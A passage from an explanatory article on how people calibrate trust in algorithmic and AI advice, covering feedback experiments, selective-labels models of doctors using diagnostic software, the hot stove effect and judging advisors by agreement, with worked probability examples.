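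Some drop in trust after a wrong answer is reasonable. A person who starts at Beta(8,2) should lower her estimate from 80% to 73% (8 ÷ 11) after one wrong answer. But a model that is right 79% of the time will be wrong on about two of every ten couples, and someone who counted all ten results would end up close to her original estimate. People who react to the latest failure by going back to their own judgment will usually be less accurate.

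Ahn and colleagues argue that this is what happened, because people's errors grew on the couple after the advice had backfired. The evidence for this step is weaker. Errors also grew among people who had no feedback, though by less, and that increase fell just short of the usual statistical threshold. If that increase is real, part of the pattern must have another cause, because these people never learned that the advice had backfired. The researchers had not planned these analyses and describe them as exploratory.

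### Why more reliance brought so little accuracy

Feedback increased the weight people gave the model by about 0.3 standard deviations, but reduced their errors by only 0.16 in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second. The 0.05 reduction could easily be due to chance.

This is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a person and her advisor are equally accurate, their errors are unrelated, and each is typically off by 10 years. If she gives the advice a weight of w, then:

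typical error = 10 × √((1 − w)² + w²)

If she ignores the advice, her error stays at 10 years. A weight of 0.5 on the advice is best and cuts the error to about 7.1 years, but a weight of 0.27 already cuts it to 7.8, about three-quarters of the possible gain. The first increases in weight help most, and later ones add little. The same is true when the advisor is more accurate than she is, although the best weight is then higher.

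Yaniv's students came close to these figures. Seeing the advice reduced their average error by 20%, from 56 years to 45. He calculated that the best weight for them to give the advice was 0.44. Using that weight each time would have reduced their errors by only another 3 to 6%, which could be chance. So under-reliance on advice can be real and widespread but reduce accuracy only slightly, provided people take some notice of the advice.

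Ahn and colleagues offer a different explanation, that feedback made people's reactions more extreme. With feedback, people went past the model's prediction in 21% of cases, compared with 8% without it, and moved away from the prediction in 7% of cases, compared with 3%. The paper calls these "overtrust" and "undertrust", but the terms describe only how far people moved, regardless of the model's accuracy. The groups with feedback had more very small errors and more very large ones, which partly cancelled out.

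Moving away from the prediction of a model that is usually more accurate than the participant is clearly a mistake, but going past the prediction is harder to judge, because Ahn and colleagues measured errors in a way that rewards extreme answers. Suppose the model gives a couple a 70% chance, and seven in ten such couples go on a second date. A participant who answers 70% will be off by 0.3 seven times in ten and by 0.7 the other three times, for an average error of 0.42. If she answers 100%, her average error is 0.30. In the experiments, people's errors shrank most when they moved about twice the distance to the model's prediction, so going a little past it probably helped on this measure.

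The payment formula instead penalised the square of the error, so the participant does better by answering 70% (an average penalty of 0.21) than 100% (0.30). Someone who learned from the outcomes that the model was good, and so raised its 70% to 90%, may have improved her score in the paper while earning less. Ahn and colleagues report that they also checked their results with squared errors.

### Results that arrive later

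Participants in the speed-dating experiments learned each outcome within seconds, while those in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2024) waited a little longer. The 288 participants looked at a graph of a stock's prices over a year and forecast its price 30 days after the graph ended. Then they saw an algorithm's forecast and could revise their own. Some participants got a good algorithm, with an average error of about 4.9%, and others got a bad one, with an average error of 18.4%, which is worse than people usually do. Tse and colleagues told all participants their algorithm's average error.

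About two-thirds of the participants first made ten practice forecasts of stock prices. They got no feedback until they had finished all ten. Then some saw the true price and their own error for each stock, and others also saw the algorithm's forecast and error. In the main task that followed, nobody saw any results.

People who had not practised relied about equally on the good and the bad algorithm, even though they knew the error figures. An average error of 18.4% is hard to interpret for someone who has never tried to forecast a stock price and doesn't know whether her own error would be 5% or 50%. After practising, people with the bad algorithm could see that they forecast better than it did. They relied on it less, but would have done better to ignore it altogether.

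But practice also reduced reliance on the good algorithm among people who could see that it was better than they were, which a tally of the results can't explain. Perhaps making ten forecasts left people feeling competent even after they saw their errors. The experiment can't separate the effect of practising from the effect of seeing results, because every participant who practised also saw results. The lower reliance on the good algorithm did little harm. Tse and colleagues found that relying on it more would not have made people significantly more accurate, which again suggests that moving the last part of the way from one's own forecast to the advice matters least.

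This experiment provides limited evidence on delay. No group saw each result immediately, so it doesn't show what the wait changed. Late outcomes are as useful as prompt ones for counting right and wrong answers, as long as the user can match them to the advice. A person who gets a result months later may have forgotten what the chatbot told her, or what she would have done without it. Tse and colleagues' participants didn't have this problem, because the wait was short and the screen showed each forecast next to its outcome.

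### Comparing 74 studies of people working with AI

Few experiments vary whether people learn the right answer. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 74 studies in which people worked with AI on tasks such as classifying images or predicting house prices. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Berger and colleagues checked whether participants in these studies had a chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Ten studies gave feedback, but none compared people who got it with people who didn't. Berger and colleagues also cite a separate survey that found feedback in only six of 124 studies.

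Berger and colleagues compared results across studies using Hedges' g, which here measures how much better a person and an AI system performed together than the better of the two did alone, in standard deviations. Zero means the pair did as well as the better one alone. The estimate was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, but the evidence for a difference was tentative.

The gap between results with and without feedback was much wider in studies that showed people explanations of the AI system's output. With explanations but no feedback, the estimated effect was −0.31, clearly below zero. With both, it was 0.3, but this estimate came from 24 of the 370 results and had a range of −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference, and these studies supplied about three-quarters of the results with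 feedback.

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help when people can check them against outcomes. For example, an explanation might show that a dating model puts a lot of weight on shared interests. A user who sees the outcomes could notice that the model is wrong about couples who have much in common but don't find each other attractive. If she never sees the outcomes, the explanation may only make the model seem convincing.

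This is plausible, but the reanalysis can't establish it, because researchers chose whether to give feedback along with everything else about their studies. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI systems did better together than apart when the people were the stronger of the two. If the researchers who gave feedback also chose tasks that people are good at, their studies would look better even if every participant had ignored the feedback. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adjusting for one of the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the effects stayed in the same direction. That makes it somewhat less likely that something other than feedback explains the result, but it can't rule out factors that nobody recorded, and ten studies are too few to adjust for many factors at once.

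Ahn and colleagues assigned both feedback and explanations at random and found no sign that either made the other more effective, in how much weight people gave the advice or in how accurate they were. This is stronger evidence against the idea that the two work better together than a comparison between studies would be, because chance alone decided who saw what. Still, ten couples may be too few for anyone to learn when an explanation points to a mistake. It is fair to conclude that feedback makes people respond to an AI system's record, but that its value in combination with explanations is unproven.

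### Whether people without feedback can be biased

Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline raised a more basic objection in 2025. According to Berger and colleagues, they argued that many experiments on AI advice don't give participants enough information for even an ideally rational person to work out the right response, so researchers have no grounds for calling those participants biased.

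Suppose two people using the counting method rely on the same model and never learn whether its answers were right. One starts at Beta(8,2), an estimate of 80%, and the other at Beta(11,9), an estimate of 55%. Neither has any reason to change their estimate, so the first will keep relying on the model heavily and the second hardly at all. If the model is right 70% of the time, both estimates are wrong, but neither person has reasoned badly. An experimenter who told them nothing about the model can conclude only that their starting beliefs were wrong.

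This is a strong objection to much of the research, and it applies to some of the results above. In the speed-dating experiments, people without feedback gave the model less weight than people with it, but that doesn't make them irrational. They may have had sensible doubts about whether a computer can predict attraction. It is still useful to know that their trust was too low, because trusting an advisor too much or too little can do just as much harm when the reasoning behind it is sound.

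Even when people get no feedback, we can sometimes tell whether they give advice the right weight. Yaniv's students knew that their advisors were people who had taken part in similar studies. Any one student might have had good reason to think she knew more history than the others, but the group as a whole couldn't be better than people like themselves. Since 28 of the 30 gave advice less than half the weight, at least some of them must have overrated their own estimates. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answers but have to guess at someone else's. This explains the habit but doesn't make it accurate, since the advisors had reasons too, and their errors were slightly smaller on average than the students' (50 years against 56).

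Tse and colleagues told participants how accurate the algorithm was and let some of them learn their own accuracy through practice. Those who practised and then faced the bad algorithm had both figures but still gave weight to forecasts that made their own worse. Calling this over-reliance doesn't require assumptions about what they believed at the start.

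## A doctor who sees results only for the biopsies she orders

In the experiments so far, researchers decided who would see the correct answers, but at work this often depends on people's own choices. A doctor who orders a biopsy finds out whether the patient had cancer, but if she decides against one, she may never know. Her opinion of a diagnostic program influences which patients she sends for a biopsy, and those biopsies are her only evidence about whether the program is right.

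In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) use a mathematical model to work out what such a doctor would come to believe. The model can show how a sensible person might go wrong, but not how often real doctors do.

### The model

In the model, a doctor and a machine each assess whether a patient needs a biopsy, one patient after another, and the doctor decides. The stakes are high, so she does whatever seems best for each patient and never orders a biopsy just to test the machine. She knows how accurate she is and that the machine is either more or less accurate, but she doesn't know which.

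Suppose, for example, that 10% of the doctor's patients are ill. She judges 75% of patients correctly, while a better machine would judge 90% correctly and a worse one 60%. These rates are the same for ill and healthy patients. She orders a biopsy if a patient seems at least as likely to be ill as the average patient. So when she and the machine disagree, she follows the machine if she thinks it is probably the better kind, and otherwise relies on her own judgment.

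After each biopsy she updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

new odds that the machine is better = old odds × (chance that a better machine would have given this advice ÷ chance that a worse one would have)

If the machine was right, she multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. If it was wrong, she multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25. If she starts at 50%, she goes up to 60% after the machine makes one correct judgment and down to 20% after it makes one mistake. Mistakes count for more because a better machine rarely makes them.

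If she doesn't order a biopsy, her belief stays the same. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias, a term from research on medical tests, where it arises when doctors mostly check the diagnoses of patients who tested positive. Suppose a hospital did biopsies only on patients whom the better machine had flagged. Every patient with a biopsy result, ill or healthy, would have been flagged. The machine would seem to catch all the illness and clear none of the healthy patients, although it correctly classifies 90% of each group.

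Computer scientists call this gap the selective labels problem when it appears in the old records used to train or test a model. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. A developer who tests a model on the bank's records can therefore report an accuracy figure that, like the loan officer's own experience, leaves out the rejected applicants.

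### What the doctor ends up believing

De Véricourt and Gurkan begin with two simpler doctors. One always follows her own judgment and only observes the machine. Out of every 100 patients, she orders a biopsy for about 30, and a better machine will have been right about 27 of those. Seeing those results multiplies her odds that the machine is better by almost 900. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this doctor always eventually learns whether the machine is better, because she chooses patients by her own opinion and so can check the machine both when it advised a biopsy and when it advised against one.

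The other doctor always follows the machine. If it is the better kind, it flags 18 patients in 100: nine of the ten who are ill, and nine of the 90 who are healthy. She sees nine successes and nine mistakes, so her odds that it is the better kind fall by a factor of nearly 7,000, and she becomes almost certain that it is the worse kind. The machine also correctly clears 81 healthy patients, while the worse kind would clear only 54, but she gives it no credit for this because the patients it clears never have a biopsy.

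In the full model, the doctor can change her mind about whom to follow. While she doubts a machine that is more accurate than she is, she relies on her own judgment, sees the machine do well on the biopsies she orders, and comes to trust it. Once she follows it, she finds that half of its alarms are false and goes back to her own judgment. When the illness is rare enough, she keeps overruling the machine from time to time but never abandons it for good. Whenever she overrules it, she is right about 75% of patients instead of the 90% she would get right by following it.

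When most patients are ill, the danger is that a worse machine will look good. Suppose a surgeon works at a specialist clinic where 80% of patients need an operation. She operates only if she is at least 80% sure, and only the operation reveals whether the patient needed it. A worse machine recommends surgery for 48 of the 80 patients who need it and 8 of the 20 who don't. If she follows it, she sees that 48 of its 56 recommendations to operate were right, and the odds she gives to its being better grow more than 4,000-fold. She doesn't see the 32 patients it missed, some of whom she would have found if she had begun by following her own judgment. Early luck can therefore decide what she ends up believing about the machine, and either belief can become permanent. The college admissions officer, who saw only the students she admitted, overrated a poor model for the same reason: most of the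 applicants would have done well anyway.

The table shows the long-run results for these accuracy figures if the doctor always orders a biopsy for patients who seem at least as likely to be ill as the average patient.

| Machine | Share of patients who are ill | Doctor who always follows the machine | Doctor who follows whichever she trusts more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than her | Below about 28% | Decides it is worse | Never makes up her mind |
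| Better than her | Above about 28% | Learns that it is better | Learns that it is better |
| Worse than her | Below about 70% | Learns that it is worse | Learns that it is worse |
| Worse than her | Above about 70% | Decides it is better | Settles on either belief |

### Whether she has to dislike machines

Professionals often overrule software that is more accurate than they are. Researchers usually attribute this to algorithm aversion, a mistrust of machines that tends to appear after people see one make a mistake. The doctor in the model has no such mistrust and takes the machine's advice whenever she believes it is probably better than her own judgment, but she still repeatedly overrules a machine that is better than she is.

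De Véricourt and Gurkan also modelled two kinds of mistrust. In the first, the doctor gives her own opinion some extra weight. This changes how good she must think the machine is before she follows it, but not the pattern of results. In the second, she overreacts to the machine's mistakes, which matters more. With the figures above, a doctor with mostly healthy patients who counts each of the machine's mistakes as three will permanently reject a better machine instead of wavering. But some overreaction would help the surgeon at the clinic. If she counted each mistake twice, she would always recognise a worse machine and would still come to trust a better one. So whether harshness towards machines is a bias worth correcting depends on which mistakes the person sees.

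### How much the result depends on ignoring the other patients

A perfectly rational doctor would update her belief about the machine even after a patient who had no biopsy. She knows nine patients in ten are healthy, so when the machine advises against a biopsy, it is probably right. Assuming her mistakes and the machine's are unrelated, she should multiply her odds that it is the better kind by about 1.47 if she agrees with it, and by about 1.27 even if she disagrees. If she knew the patient was healthy, she would multiply them by 1.5, so not knowing changes her update surprisingly little.

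De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who reasons this way always learns the truth. In the example with few ill patients, she learns it even if she gives unverified cases only about a third of the weight they deserve. The model's pessimistic results therefore hold only if people give these cases much less weight than they deserve. That may be realistic, since a patient who goes home without a biopsy gives a busy doctor no reason to think about the machine again, but it is an assumption about psychology that the proofs can't support.

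The model also leaves out that some of the missing results turn up later. A patient whose tumour everyone missed will probably come back, but a healthy patient won't return to report that she is still healthy. These late results would help the surgeon, who would hear about some of the 32 patients the worse machine had missed. They would make things slightly worse for the doctor with a better machine, because nearly all of them would be bad news.

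The results also describe what happens after an unlimited number of patients with a machine that never changes. A hospital that replaces its software every two years may never reach that point, though the example suggests that 100 patients can be enough to do a lot of damage.

### The hot stove effect

The doctor in the model sees the machine's advice on every patient, even when she ignores it, so her own biopsies keep showing her that it was right. Her distrust of a better machine therefore never becomes permanent. Someone who gives up on a chatbot stops getting its answers, so she no longer sees evidence that could change her mind.

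Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that anyone who repeats what worked and drops what didn't will be biased against options that look worse at first than they are. Someone who overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, but someone who underrates it avoids it and so doesn't find out. The bias is strongest against risky and new options, and Denrell and March suggest it could explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change even if they don't.

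Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time and the people using it are right 62% of the time. People use the AI as long as they expect it to be more accurate than they are, and they find out whether it was right only when they follow it. They all start with a Beta(2,1) prior on its accuracy, which has a mean of 67%, so they try it.

- After a wrong first answer (a 20% chance), a user is at Beta(2,2). Her estimate is 50%, so she stops.
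- After a right answer and then a wrong one (0.8 × 0.2, or 16%), she is at Beta(3,2). Her estimate is 60%, so she also stops.

Within two uses, 36% of people abandon an AI system that would have raised their accuracy from 62% to 80%. A few more leave after later mistakes, bringing the total to about 44%. The rest keep using it, and their estimates of its accuracy settle at 80%. The average estimate across all users ends up at about 69%, even though every user counted correctly and nobody started out too pessimistic to try the system.

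If the AI had been right only 50% of the time, no such error would have lasted, because anyone who overrated it would have kept using it, seen it fail and stopped.

The effect also depends on how good people are without help. Users who are right only 45% of the time on their own would keep using the AI after a wrong first answer, because they would still estimate its accuracy at 50%, which is better than theirs. Only 4% of them would leave within two uses. On these assumptions, people who know a subject fairly well are the most likely to drop a useful AI system too early, while beginners tend to stay long enough to find out how good it is.

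### Using a source less instead of giving it up

Few people give up chatbots entirely after a bad answer. They are more likely to use them less or to stop asking about a certain subject. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias still occurs in this milder case.

In his main example, an option's payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each person tries the option twice, then ten more times if those two payoffs average more than zero, or once more if they don't. She then averages all the payoffs she has seen. That average is below zero for 58.7% of people, and its mean across everyone is −0.14.

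This happens because later tries dilute a good first impression more than a bad one. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more tries will on average bring the overall mean down to 2 ÷ 12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, a single extra try will on average bring it up only to −2 ÷ 3, or about −0.67. The bias disappears with enough tries, but someone who is using a source less may take a very long time to make that many.

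Denrell shows that even if everyone updates by Bayes' rule, most people (between 53% and 58% in his examples) end up too pessimistic. Beliefs are still correct on average, because the minority who had a good start collect more evidence and hold stronger opinions.

Denrell also proves the reverse, which may matter more for chatbots. People who collect more evidence after a bad impression than after a good one end up too optimistic. Suppose a journalist checks two facts from a chatbot's report, then checks ten more if they look shaky but only one more if they look fine. With Denrell's numbers reversed, 58.7% of such journalists would rate the chatbot too highly, because they correct an unfairly bad first impression but keep an unfairly good one.

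People who learn about an advisor by using it, such as the owner of a spreadsheet tool that she can take or leave, tend to under-trust it because they stop using one that disappoints them. People who use an advisor regardless, and learn about it only when they check its answers, tend to over-trust it if they check mainly when they are suspicious. An example is someone who relies on a chatbot every day and looks things up only when an answer seems odd.

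### Trusting strangers

In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), the psychologists Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested the idea on trust between people. They showed participants short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one with money. According to *The Trust Gap*, the psychologist Jeremy Dean's account of the study, it had 120 participants and 56 videos. Each participant had €7.50 to keep or hand over. Handing it over could turn it into €30, and the stranger then decided whether to give back half.

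Participants expected 52% of the strangers to share, but 80% did. This mattered for their decisions because €7.50 is worth risking for a chance at €15 only if at least half of strangers share. The risk hardly seems worthwhile at the 52% they expected, but at 80%, handing over the money brings in €12 on average.

Some participants learned a stranger's decision only if they had trusted that stranger, some learned it every time, and some never did. Those who learned it every time became less cynical than both other groups. Their average estimate of strangers' trustworthiness reached 71%, still below the true figure, and they handed over the money 70% of the time. Offering people money for accurate estimates did not eliminate the cynicism.

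A rival explanation, summarized in Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, is that people in a sense underestimate strangers on purpose, because being cheated hurts more than missing a good deal. That may be part of the reason, but such a cautious habit shouldn't fade within an hour just because people also see the outcomes of the deals they turned down.

The hot stove effect doesn't quite account for the result either. Suppose someone trusts 28 of the 56 strangers, and 22 of those 28 share the money. That is 79%, far more than she expected, so she should become more trusting if she counts only what she saw. She would not become more trusting if she assumed that the other 28 would have cheated her, because she would then put the total at 22 out of 56, or 39%, and feel that she had picked the right people.

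### Filling in the missing outcomes

There is some evidence that people do make such assumptions. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin and colleagues (2007) had people learn a decision task with selective feedback. Participants filled in the outcomes they hadn't seen using their general knowledge of the task. This didn't hurt their performance, which counts against the more pessimistic theories. If a person's general idea of the task is about right, her guesses about the missing cases will be about right too.

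But when that idea is wrong, her guesses preserve the mistake. *Human Rationality Observing or Inferring Reality*, a doctoral thesis, reports that people formed biased beliefs when they filled in missing information with their own inferences and stored these in memory alongside real experience.

The user who stopped using the AI system after one wrong answer is at Beta(2,2). If she tried it again, two right answers in a row would raise her estimate to 67%, enough for her to start using it regularly. But she might first answer ten questions without it, each time vaguely assuming that it would have had an even chance of being right. If she counts those guesses as five right answers and five wrong ones, she reaches Beta(7,7). Her estimate is still 50%, but it would now take five right answers in a row to bring her back, because she has become surer of her opinion without any contact with the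 AI.

The doctor might similarly count each patient who had no biopsy as a case she got right, whereas de Véricourt and Gurkan assume that she disregards these patients. If nearly everyone is healthy, she would be right about most of them. But each time she overruled the machine's advice to do a biopsy, she would also count the case as a mistake by the machine, which would lower her opinion of it.

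Nobody seems to have tested directly which of these things doctors do. A researcher could ask doctors who have used a program for some months to estimate how often it was right about patients they never followed up.

### Players who turn down advice keep turning it down

If people avoid a good algorithm only because they can't see its results, they should return to it once they can see what it would have done for them. *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to this with rock-paper-scissors. The game suits this test because people don't play at random. They often open with rock, for example, and tend to repeat a choice that has just won. An algorithm that learns these habits can beat them more often than chance, though it will still lose many rounds.

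Participants played four sets of 50 rounds for money, at first without help. In the later sets, players with support chose a move, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then kept or changed their choice. After every round they could see how both options would have turned out.

Participants often used the advice too little, particularly if the algorithm had made mistakes early on. After following the advice, they reacted to the result in various ways. But after rejecting it, they tended to keep rejecting it, even though they could see what they would have won by following it.

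The hot stove effect can't explain that, because no outcome was missing. Players may have paid more attention to what happened to them than to what would have happened, or they may have liked making the decision themselves. Some may have distrusted the algorithm throughout, in which case one rejection didn't cause the next. The experiment does show that showing people an outcome doesn't guarantee that they will act on it.

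In 2015 experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, which Gill and colleagues cite, participants watched an algorithm make more accurate forecasts than they or another person did. Many still didn't want to leave the task to it. This algorithm aversion arose even though participants had seen the results, so de Véricourt and Gurkan's model is best read as a second explanation for the same behaviour. When a doctor overrules good software, an observer can't tell from that alone which explanation applies.

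### Showing what the rejected advice would have achieved

In the model, showing the doctor every outcome solves the problem completely, because she sees whether the machine was right even when she doesn't act, and her belief converges to the truth. The strangers experiment also supports this, although estimates closed only about two-thirds of the gap between 52% and 80%. In the rock-paper-scissors game, people who saw every outcome still underused the advice.

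In ESMT Berlin's press release on the research, *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), Gurkan argues that people need to learn from machines all the time, "not just selectively". That is easy in a game but hard in a hospital, where nobody will biopsy patients who probably don't need it just to test the software. A hospital could instead try doctors and software together on old cases with known outcomes. But those records have the selective labels problem, so the hospital would need some cases that doctors had followed up for reasons unrelated to their suspicions, such as patients in a screening trial.

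An ordinary user has an easier option: deciding in advance how long to try an advisor before judging it. In the example with the AI that is right 80% of the time, suppose everybody committed to ten questions. Only 12% would then have an estimate below 62%, compared with the 36% who would otherwise have left within two questions. But as Denrell and March point out, every protection of this kind also keeps people longer with options that really are bad. If the AI were right only 40% of the time, 84% of users would leave within two questions without the ten-question rule, and with it users would each get about two more wrong answers than if they had worked alone.

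Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) found that such practice can make people more willing to use an algorithm and more discerning about when to rely on it. In three experiments, they told participants how accurate an algorithm was and used training and summary scores to show them how well they did on their own. Participants ignored the algorithm when the task was easy and relied on it when the task was hard. When they had more chances to learn about the algorithm, they relied on it more and did more to test its recommendations.

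## Judging an advisor by how often it agrees with you

People who never find out whether an advisor was right usually still have their own opinion, and they can notice whether the advisor shares it. Suppose a birdwatcher uses an app to tell willow warblers from chiffchaffs, two small birds that look almost the same. The bird flies off, so she never finds out which it was. But if she is fairly good at telling them apart, an app that often agrees with her probably is too.

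Pescetelli and Yeung think people judge an advisor by how often it agrees with them, and give the most weight to questions they feel sure about. They call this agreement in confidence and tested it in three experiments published in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*.

### Why agreement carries information

Suppose the birdwatcher is right with probability a, the app is right with probability b, and their mistakes are unrelated. There are only two possible answers, so they agree when both are right and also when both are wrong:

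chance of agreeing = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If she is right 70% of the time, an app that is right 90% of the time will agree with her on about 66% of the birds, and an app that is right 70% of the time will agree with her on about 58%. The better app is 20 points more accurate but agrees with her only 8 points more often.

Chance can easily hide a gap that small. To have an 80% chance of telling the two apps apart at the usual 5% significance level, she would need about 570 birds for each app. If someone told her the right answers, she would need only about 60 for each. The table shows how these figures depend on her skill.

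| How often she is right | Agreement with the 90% app | Agreement with the 70% app | Birds needed with each app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| 60% | 58% | 54% | 2,400 |
| 70% | 66% | 58% | 570 |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 230 |
| 90% | 82% | 66% | 110 |
| 100% | 90% | 70% | 60 |

Someone who is only guessing between two answers agrees with every independent advisor half the time, however accurate the advisor is, so she can't use agreement to tell good advisors from bad ones. People who know little about a subject, and so need advice the most, therefore have the most trouble judging it this way.

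She also needs to know how good she is. To work out the app's accuracy from its agreement rate, she can turn the formula round:

b = (agreement rate − (1 − a)) ÷ (2a − 1)

With a = 0.7 and an agreement rate of 66%, the formula gives the app's correct accuracy, 90%. If she is right 70% of the time but believes she is right 90% of the time, she gets 0.56 ÷ 0.8, or 70%, because she blames the app for disagreements that were her own mistakes. She would put the worse app at 60%, so she under-trusts both apps, and the better one by more. If she skips the formula and treats the agreement rate as the app's accuracy, she assumes that she is never wrong and puts the better app at 66%.

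### Counting some agreements more than others

The birdwatcher needs fewer birds to tell the apps apart if she knows which of her own answers are reliable. Suppose she sees half the birds clearly and identifies 90% of those correctly, then guesses at the rest and gets 50% right. Her average is still 70%. Both apps agree with her guesses half the time, so counting the guesses only adds noise. On the clear sightings, the better app agrees with her 82% of the time and the worse one 66%. If she counts only those, she needs about 110 clear sightings with each app, or about 230 birds in all instead of 570.

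Pescetelli and Yeung compared three simple rules that a person could use to keep score:

- The accuracy rule counts the advisor's right and wrong answers, so it needs outcome feedback.
- The agreement rule counts every agreement as a right answer and every disagreement as a wrong one.
- The confidence rule divides each count according to how sure the person was. If she was 90% sure and the advisor agreed, she adds 0.9 to its right answers and 0.1 to its wrong ones. If it disagreed, she does the reverse. If she was guessing, she adds 0.5 to each either way.

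The confidence rule is better for ranking advisors than for estimating their accuracy. In the example, it would estimate the better app's accuracy at about 63% and the worse one's at 56%. Both estimates are far too low because she never uses what she has learned about the app to decide whether she or the app is more likely to be right.

It also works only if people feel surer when they are right. They do in the dot-counting task that Pescetelli and Yeung used, but only slightly. In *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making*, Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung (2021) had 24 people do this task and rate their confidence on a 50-point scale. Their confidence averaged 18 when they were right and 14 when they were wrong. Real confidence is therefore a much weaker guide than the birdwatcher's split between clear sightings and guesses.

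### Counting dots

In the first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and had to say which held more. One box had about 210 dots and the other about 190. The computer kept adjusting the difference so that everyone got about 71% right.

After each answer, participants rated how sure they were. They then saw a photograph of one of four virtual advisors and heard a recorded voice give its opinion, either confidently ("I'm sure it was on the left!") or less so ("I think it was on the left"), before answering again. Each advisor gave its opinion 100 times. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The other half heard nothing, though everyone saw their overall score after every 50 trials. Because all four advisors appeared equally often, participants couldn't use this score to tell which advisor was better, but they could use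 it to judge roughly how good they were at the task.

Two of the advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60%. In each pair, one advisor was always right when it said it was sure, while the other sounded sure equally often whether it was right or wrong.

Pescetelli and Yeung measured trust by asking participants to rate the advisors after every second block. They measured influence, a form of reliance, by how much participants' confidence rose when an advisor agreed with them and fell when it disagreed. Participants trusted the accurate advisors more and were more influenced by them, as they were with advisors whose confidence was informative. The researchers found no reliable difference between participants who heard the tone and those who didn't.

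People without feedback therefore learned something, but how much is less clear. There were only 23 of them, so the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit of feedback. When this group was analyzed separately, the better advisors clearly influenced them more, but the differences in their ratings fell just short of statistical significance.

The formula predicts that the 80% advisors would agree with participants about 63% of the time and the 60% advisors about 54%. Going by the table, a participant would need more than 500 questions with each advisor to be reasonably sure of that difference. But someone who tallied agreements perfectly over 100 questions with one advisor of each kind would find the better one ahead almost nine times in ten. One hundred questions with each can therefore produce a clear group average, because many weak preferences in the right direction add up, even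 if no single participant had good grounds for confidence.

Agreement could also reveal whether an advisor's confidence was informative. The 60% advisor with informative confidence was right every time it said it was sure and 20% of the time when it said it wasn't. By the formula, it should have agreed with participants about 71% of the time when sure and 38% when unsure. It was also potentially the most useful of the four, because anyone who followed it when it was sure and did the opposite when it wasn't would have been right 90% of the time. Still, the advisors who were right more often influenced participants more on average.

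Pescetelli and Yeung then ran the three rules on the participants' answers and the advice they had received. All three favoured the advisors that people favoured, so this experiment can't show which rule, if any, people were using.

### When an advisor shares your mistakes

The formula assumes that the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, but often they aren't, because people read the same news or fall for the same misleading clue. Pescetelli and Yeung included related mistakes in a second experiment with 46 participants and four new advisors. They set how often each advisor agreed when the participant was right and when the participant was wrong, so that accuracy and agreement could vary separately.

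The table shows the four advisors, assuming the participant is right 70% of the time. The last column, calculated from the researchers' design, shows how often she is right when the advisor agrees with her.

| Advisor's accuracy | Overall agreement | Agrees when she is right | Agrees when she is wrong | She is right when it agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 93% | 50% | 81% |
| 80% | 60% | 79% | 17% | 92% |
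| 60% | 80% | 79% | 83% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 64% | 50% | 75% |

The advisor in the third row is the dangerous one because it agrees with five out of six of her mistakes. Its agreement gives her no reason to be more confident, since she is right 69% of the time when it agrees and 70% of the time overall. The advisor in the second row contradicts her twice as often, but it catches five out of six of her mistakes.

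A participant who assumed that the advisors' mistakes were unrelated to hers, and believed that she was right 90% of the time, would rank the two advisors in the wrong order. Using the formula, she would estimate that the advisor that shares her mistakes is right 88% of the time and the one that catches them is right 63% of the time. If she knew that she was right only 70% of the time, she could infer from 80% agreement that the advisor shares some of her mistakes, because an advisor whose mistakes were unrelated to hers would agree with her at most 70% of the time, even if it were always right.

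Among people without feedback, agreement accounted for about 18% of the variation in their ratings of the advisors, and accuracy made no detectable difference. When it came to reliance, they were still influenced mostly by the advisors who agreed with them, but accuracy also had a small effect, on the borderline of statistical significance. The confidence rule can produce that small effect, because an accurate advisor tends to agree with participants on questions they got right, and they feel slightly surer about those.

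People who heard the tone rated advisors mostly by accuracy, which accounted for about 20% of the variation in their ratings. But agreement still accounted for about 6%, even though they could have seen from the information they had that advisors with different agreement rates were equally accurate.

This could happen simply because people discount opinions that contradict their own, without learning anything about the advisor. Pescetelli and Yeung checked this by looking separately at the times when advisors disagreed with the participant. Even then, advisors who usually agreed had more influence, so people had formed an impression of each advisor and carried it from one question to the next.

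### Agreeing at the right moment

A third experiment tested whether people give more weight to agreement when they feel sure of their own answer. Its three advisors were all right 70% of the time and agreed with participants 58% of the time. They differed only in when they agreed. When participants had answered correctly, the "bias-sharing" advisor agreed with 80% of the answers they felt surest about and 60% of those they felt least sure about. The "anti-bias" advisor did the reverse, and the third agreed with 70% in both cases.

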